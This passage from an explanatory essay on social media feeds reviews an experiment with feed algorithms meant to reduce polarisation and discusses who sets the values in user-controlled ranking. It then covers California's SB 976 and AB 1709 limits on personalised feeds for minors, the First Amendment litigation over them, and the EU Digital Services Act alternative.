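| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
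|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that matched the user's interests, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised the same qualities without lowering anything | Not significant |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which a party's supporters took unexpected positions | Not significant |
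| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value | Not significant |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is very small. If 100 people were ranked by how polarised they are, it would move someone in the middle by about one place. The effect includes a 1.5-point fall in the gap between how warmly people felt about the two parties. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the fall would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how slowly the gap has grown. Part of the fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

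The combined result passed the usual test of statistical significance, which an ineffective treatment would pass one time in twenty. The team tested ten main outcomes, so one significant result could be luck. It is more believable because all five algorithms had effects in the same direction and because earlier experiments had found effects of similar size. In Levy's 2021 experiment, asking people to subscribe on Facebook to news outlets from the other side reduced the gap by about one point.

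Meta's 2020 experiments, by contrast, found no detectable effect on polarisation. The organisers' summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests this is because Meta tested different changes, such as a chronological feed and fewer reshares. An effect this small would also be easy to miss.

Participants in the Challenge came to trust people in general slightly more, by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, empathy between groups, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. They found no change in knowledge of the news either, even among people whose feeds had extra news for months.

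About 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 of those completed the last survey. The dropout rate didn't differ between the groups, so dropout is less likely to have biased the comparison, but people who keep a research tool on their computer for months may not be typical. Participants also had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, and the extension couldn't change the feeds on their phones.

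### Less polarisation, slightly worse feeds

The new feeds made people's experience of social media a little worse. An index of good and bad experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations, which is more than polarisation fell. Most of the drop came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064).

The team doesn't know why. They say in their summary that they did no iterative testing with users, and that more news about the other side may just be "a downer". Both algorithms also added posts from accounts people didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. If so, the problem might lie more in the execution than in the goal. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm reduced polarisation by about as much as Add News without a significant fall in this index, so a drop in polarisation doesn't always come with a drop in the index.

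People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Nobody has explained this pattern. Diverse Approval was an exception. It reduced time on X and had no clear effect on the other two.

These experiments tested the effect of changing a participant's feed while everyone else's stayed the same. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform used such a ranking for everyone. The ranking would then cover phones, and people who had become less hostile might post less hostile things. Politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write differently, which is plausible given what political parties told Facebook's researchers. But people would learn to game the new formula.

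The researchers had planned to reward nuance, but they removed the classifier for it because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. On a live platform, people could have learned to game it by writing longer comments. The researchers also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation because these kept flagging constructive posts.

Simulated platforms allow researchers to change everyone's feed at once, but in experiments where people used them, the effects have been inconclusive. The effects may also not carry over to real platforms. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* reports an earlier experiment with a simulated feed, in which moving antidemocratic posts down did not measurably reduce engagement.

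### Who chooses the values?

Other people make choices that limit Joan's control before she touches the sliders. Researchers picked Schwartz's list, wrote the definitions and selected the example posts that GPT-4o works from. Someone also has to decide where the sliders start, which may matter most because so few people change any settings. The slider experiments don't show how many people would move a slider by choice, because the researchers paid the participants and required them to move at least one.

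Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention that a company could infer the weights from what people do instead of asking them. But that would bring back the problems of inferring preferences from behaviour. If Joan keeps arguing with people who complain about cyclists, a system might give a high weight to whatever values their posts express.

A government could require platforms to use the same method to promote posts that express obedience to rules and demote those that express independent thought for the whole population. A platform's owner could also do this quietly. Users might never notice, because it would reorder posts without deleting any. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the risk that platforms or governments could force values on people. Their method could run in a user's own browser or on a network where people choose their feeds, which would make that harder.

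Giving users control has a different drawback, since they could shut out every value they dislike. The researchers suggest limits based on what the population as a whole sees, so that nobody could mute a value completely. But this would give some control back to whoever sets the limits.

Wrong labels affect some people more than others. Language models tend to reflect Western values, and existing moderation systems sometimes mistake posts in which people describe racist abuse for abuse. The Challenge's algorithm that lowered moral outrage could have a similar effect on people with good reasons to be angry. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not to get rid of it, but a classifier that scores posts for outrage doesn't measure whether the outrage is deserved.

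A milder version of this dispute is under way in Britain. The law requires television sets to give public broadcasters prominence, but it doesn't cover video platforms. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a House of Lords transcript, the BBC's director-general Matt Brittin said that platforms would compare their algorithms to the old BBC1 schedule and argue that nobody should interfere. Brittin, who used to work for Google, suggested more openness about how ranking works, and perhaps a shelf of suitable providers for people who search for news. Streaming Media Global's *YouTube praises UK creativity; pushes back on forced prominence* reports the opposing argument that viewers would have to "wade through content they may not want" and that British creators would lose income.

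In August, Brittin went further and proposed a public service version of YouTube, with its own algorithm. Timandra Harkness, in UnHerd (2026), doubted that it would win back people who think the BBC ignores their views, because "somebody will have selected the content". That objection would apply to any alternative, including YouTube's own ranking, but it is stronger against a broadcaster that claims to act for everyone, since a private company doesn't have to make that claim.

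### Does it cost the company money?

Stray and colleagues say their results show that platforms aren't necessarily on the "Pareto frontier" between business and society, where a company couldn't do better for society without doing worse for itself. The result on X supports this, because people became slightly less polarised across the experiment and spent more time on X. If X had already been getting as much time as possible from these users, re-ordering their posts shouldn't have increased it.

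But X may not be trying to maximise minutes on desktop computers. Its formula gives much more weight to replies and shares than to time spent. The experiment also didn't measure revenue, which depends on the adverts people see and how they respond.

The losses elsewhere were small for each person but could still matter to a company. If each of the 1.4 billion people who used Facebook daily at the end of 2017 spent 22 seconds less on it a day, the total loss would be about 8.6 million hours a day. That is about a sixth of the drop Facebook accepted when it cut back on viral videos that year.

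Whether profit conflicts with other values therefore seems to depend on the change and the platform. Facebook could stop rewarding angry reactions without measurably reducing activity, but its first, stronger demotion of posts that were "bad for the world" reduced visits. The BBC's experience also suggests that profit isn't the only reason recommenders rely on clicks. The BBC has no shareholders and a legal duty to do more than entertain, but it still ended up counting clicks because it had no better measure.

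Some members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools for making such feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets people choose between ranking algorithms. Users will be able to leave these feeds whenever they like, which will give a better idea of whether people want them.

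## California's limits on personalised feeds for children

Two California laws restrict platforms from using a child's behaviour to choose what the child sees. SB 976 allows it with a parent's consent, while AB 1709, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, forbids it for anyone under 16. Meta, TikTok and Google have gone to court, arguing that ranking posts is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Judges therefore have to decide whether a feed is the company's own speech or an automated response to users' behaviour.

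### What the two laws restrict

SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of September 2024, calls a personalised feed an "addictive feed". The definition depends on the data the feed uses, not on whether anyone gets addicted. A feed counts if it recommends, selects or prioritises several items that users have made or shared, based even partly on information that the user provides or that is linked to the user or their device. That information clearly includes clicks and seconds watched. Netflix seems to fall outside the definition because its members don't upload the films.

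A platform needs a parent's verified consent before it gives a personalised feed to someone it knows is under 18. Even with consent, a default setting limits the feed to one hour a day unless the parent changes it. The platform must also let parents make an unpersonalised feed the default. The California Attorney General points out that young people can still search, follow or block particular sources, and see a chronological feed.

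AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is stricter. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), bans personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, even with parental consent, and lets the Attorney General ban other features by regulation. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) also lists endless scrolling as banned, but the signed text does not name it.

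Suppose Joan's 15-year-old niece, Mia, lives in California and plays the guitar. The table shows how the laws seem to treat different reasons for showing Mia a post.

| Why the app shows Mia a post | SB 976 | AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| She lingered on guitar videos last week | Only with a parent's consent | No |
| She moved a slider to ask for more posts about caring | Probably only with a parent's consent | Probably not |
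| She follows the guitar teacher who posted it | Yes | Yes, but a video can't start by itself |
| She has just searched for guitar chords | Yes, if the app doesn't keep the search | Yes, if the app doesn't keep the search |
| It is popular with everybody | Yes | Yes |

The exception for requests covers particular posts and creators, so a general request for more posts that express some value probably doesn't qualify. If so, the laws treat most stated preferences like inferred ones, and Mia couldn't use a feed like Jahanbakhsh and colleagues'. European regulators want TikTok to move towards stated preferences.

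The laws leave a bigger gap for ranking by popularity. A platform could still show every 15-year-old the posts that get the most comments, because that ranking uses no information about the individual child. The laws restrict how platforms infer one child's preferences, but still let them optimise for engagement and so promote any values it favours.

AB 1709 sets fines of up to $50,000 per affected child for a knowing violation and up to $25,000 for a negligent one. A platform that knowingly gave personalised feeds to 10,000 under-16s could be fined up to $500 million, although a court must consider the platform's size, its efforts to comply, and how serious and prolonged the violation was.

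The bill started as a complete ban on social media for under-16s. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that lobbied for the change, welcomed the narrower version. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026) that the amended bill still amounts to a ban and threatens everyone's privacy. The final text lets under-16s keep accounts that have the banned features switched off, but a platform that doesn't offer such accounts must delete the accounts of its under-16 users.

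The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a platform can't treat children differently without working out which users are children. From January 2027, SB 976 will apply to every user in California unless the platform knows or has reasonably determined that the person is an adult. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for its draft rules lets companies choose how to determine age, as long as the method is reasonably effective and they can test its accuracy. Companies could also rely on an age signal from a phone's operating system or app store.

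### The Supreme Court's reservation

Both sides rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The Court said that Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they apply content standards to their main feeds, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. But a footnote said the Court did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a platform expresses itself through an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

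NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, then challenged SB 976. In December 2024, Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block the rules on personalised feeds because NetChoice hadn't shown that most of the feeds they covered were expressive. But he blocked the parts that restricted notifications at certain hours and made companies disclose how many minors used their services.

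The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, mostly agreed in September 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) described a spectrum. An algorithm that carries out people's editorial directions or promotes a platform's own message is at one end and is likely to be protected speech, while one that merely reflects "users' revealed preferences to them" is at the other and probably isn't. A court has to know how a feed works to place it on this spectrum, so NetChoice, a trade association, couldn't argue the point on behalf of all its members. Its challenge to the law as a whole also failed, because NetChoice hadn't described the full range of services the law covers.

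The Ninth Circuit did block a rule that hid like counts from minors by default. A like count is information, so the rule restricted speech based on its content, and California had to use the least restrictive method available. Nelson suggested that the state could encourage voluntary filters instead. Judging by Meta's internal figures, mentioned earlier, such filters would probably be much less effective, because hardly anyone hides like counts unless Meta hides them by default.

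### A mirror and a blank

Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own cases in November 2025, each describing its own system. Meta (2025) said its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. On 5 August 2026, Davila rejected all three requests to block the law.

In his ruling, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) reduced the companies' message to a sentence with a blank: we think you will find ____ interesting. He reasoned that the company wrote the sentence, but an algorithm fills in the blank from the user's history. A series of cat videos therefore doesn't reflect any executive's view that cats are good. He called the feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

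Davila sees moderation as different from personalisation because people at Meta express their own moral judgement when they write a rule against hate speech. SB 976 doesn't restrict those rules. The companies argued that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate, but Davila found that they happen at different steps, with moderation largely deciding which posts are eligible before the system predicts what each user will like. The companies also pointed out that their employees choose the system's goal, such as maximising engagement. He replied that choosing this goal isn't itself an expressive message.

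The companies also argued from young people's right to receive information. Davila answered that young people can still search for anything on the platform. That is true, but Mia can only search for things she has thought of. Clay Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, criticised the ruling for harming both platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The scale of the platforms supports the point about minors. Rijo (2026), in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, quotes TikTok's statement that Americans uploaded more than 7 billion videos in 2025, more than any person could sift through.

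The companies asked Davila to block the law during their appeal, and Meta said the law would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", as MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026) reported. He refused, finding they hadn't shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in early November.

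Meta sued over AB 1709 as well, on 4 November. Its complaint repeats the free-speech argument and adds one based on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that limits platforms' liability for other people's posts (Rijo, 2026, *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*). Meta presents its own settings for teenagers as a better alternative, but it had agreed to many of them in an August settlement with California. TikTok has also sued over AB 1709.

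### Does the feed speak for the company?

The companies' descriptions of their feeds have made it harder to argue that the feeds are their own speech. In the Californian litigation, Meta says its intended message is that users' "particular interests and preferences are reflected" in its services. YouTube's Todd Beaupré similarly defended long videos by saying that people get them because they want them. This defence is useful against critics because it makes viewers responsible for what they see, but on the Ninth Circuit's spectrum, the more faithfully a feed follows its users, the less likely it is to be the company's speech. If TikTok's feed is its own editorial speech, then the company has some responsibility for deciding to show a lonely teenager hundreds of sad videos.

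Meta's free-speech claim is in tension with its use of Section 230, because Meta presents the arrangement of posts as its own expression while stressing that the posts are other people's. The two positions can be consistent, since a newspaper editor who chooses which letters to publish is also selecting other people's words. Still, Meta is asking for an editor's rights together with a legal protection that newspapers don't have for the letters they print.

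The best reply is that giving an audience what it wants is a normal part of editing. A tabloid editor who picks stories purely because they sell has the same constitutional protection as one who picks them out of conviction. A bookseller who recommends a novel based on a customer's past purchases is still speaking to that customer. A group of law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, made the legal version of this argument to the Ninth Circuit in September. Their brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026), argues that free speech covers how a speaker presents something as well as what the speaker says, and that this includes deciding which messages belong together.

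Davila accepts that a speaker may use information about its audience to make a message more persuasive, but he thinks these feeds have no underlying message to tailor. The bookseller has presumably formed an opinion of the novel, while a recommender system only has to predict that Mia will watch the video.

The weights are a better example of judgement than the predictions. Facebook's staff chose the weights in its 2018 formula to promote conversation between friends, an aim the company announced publicly. Two companies with identical predictions about Mia could show her very different posts if they chose different weights, so her feed doesn't simply reflect her own preferences. Davila's account of ranking gives these choices too little attention.

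A company can make a judgement without expressing a message, though. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till has made a judgement about what sells, but few shoppers would see that as a message. Users would also struggle to find a message in a formula that most companies keep secret. But Davila himself cites a ruling on parades in which the Supreme Court held that speech doesn't need a narrow, easily stated message to be protected. The law here is unsettled.

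A feed can embed a value without expressing a message. Facebook's extra points for angry reactions favoured divisive posts, although nobody at the company seems to have wanted to endorse anger. The courts could therefore decide that a feed isn't speech without deciding that it is neutral. Davila comes close to treating it as neutral when he agrees with the state that these feeds are like "dumb pipes". That description fits poorly with a formula like X's, which gives replies far more weight than likes.

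SB 976 also leaves companies free to express most editorial views. YouTube could show every 15-year-old a list chosen by its staff, or promote videos it considers accurate, as long as it didn't tailor the selection to each child. This seems to be the state's strongest argument, because the law restricts one way of choosing posts rather than the views a company can express through its choices. The companies could reply that a law against tailoring a newspaper to its readers would still restrict the newspaper.

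### What the state has to show about habits

California also argues that personalised feeds harm children. In its October brief to the Ninth Circuit, quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), it called them "habit-forming, addictive". There is good evidence that ranked feeds hold people's attention, since Facebook users spent a fifth less time there when researchers gave them a chronological feed. But those users were adults, and spending longer on an app isn't the same as being addicted to it. AB 1709's preamble cites brain-imaging research on teenagers who habitually check social media. That research is closer to the state's concern, but the preamble describes it as being about checking social media in general, so it can't show how much of any effect comes from personalisation.

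These gaps matter little while judges hold that the feeds aren't speech. If the Ninth Circuit disagreed, the gaps would matter, but California could still win. That court has found that SB 976 as a whole doesn't single out speech by its content, so a judge would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. This test asks whether the law serves an important interest without restricting far more speech than necessary. The rule that makes minors' accounts private by default passed it in 2025. Restricting the main feed is a bigger step, and a court would probably want better evidence for it.

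### The European alternative

Under Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must explain in plain language which main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count for more than others, but they don't have to publish the numerical weights. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed or a list of the most popular videos would qualify.

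Adults get this option as well as children, but platforms can keep the personalised feed as the default. Neither article requires platforms to publish how many people switch, so the evidence is indirect. Platform staff report that only a few percent of users ever use a ranking control, while 24% of the active American users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had already chosen the chronological feed. Neither figure measures the use of Article 38, but they suggest that most Europeans probably stay with the personalised feed, and that the share who leave it depends a lot on how easy the alternative is to find.

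California has made non-personalised feeds the default for children, which will probably change far more feeds than Europe's opt-out does. SB 976 lets families choose personalisation, but under AB 1709, children can't have a personalised feed until they turn 16, even if they and their parents want one after careful thought.
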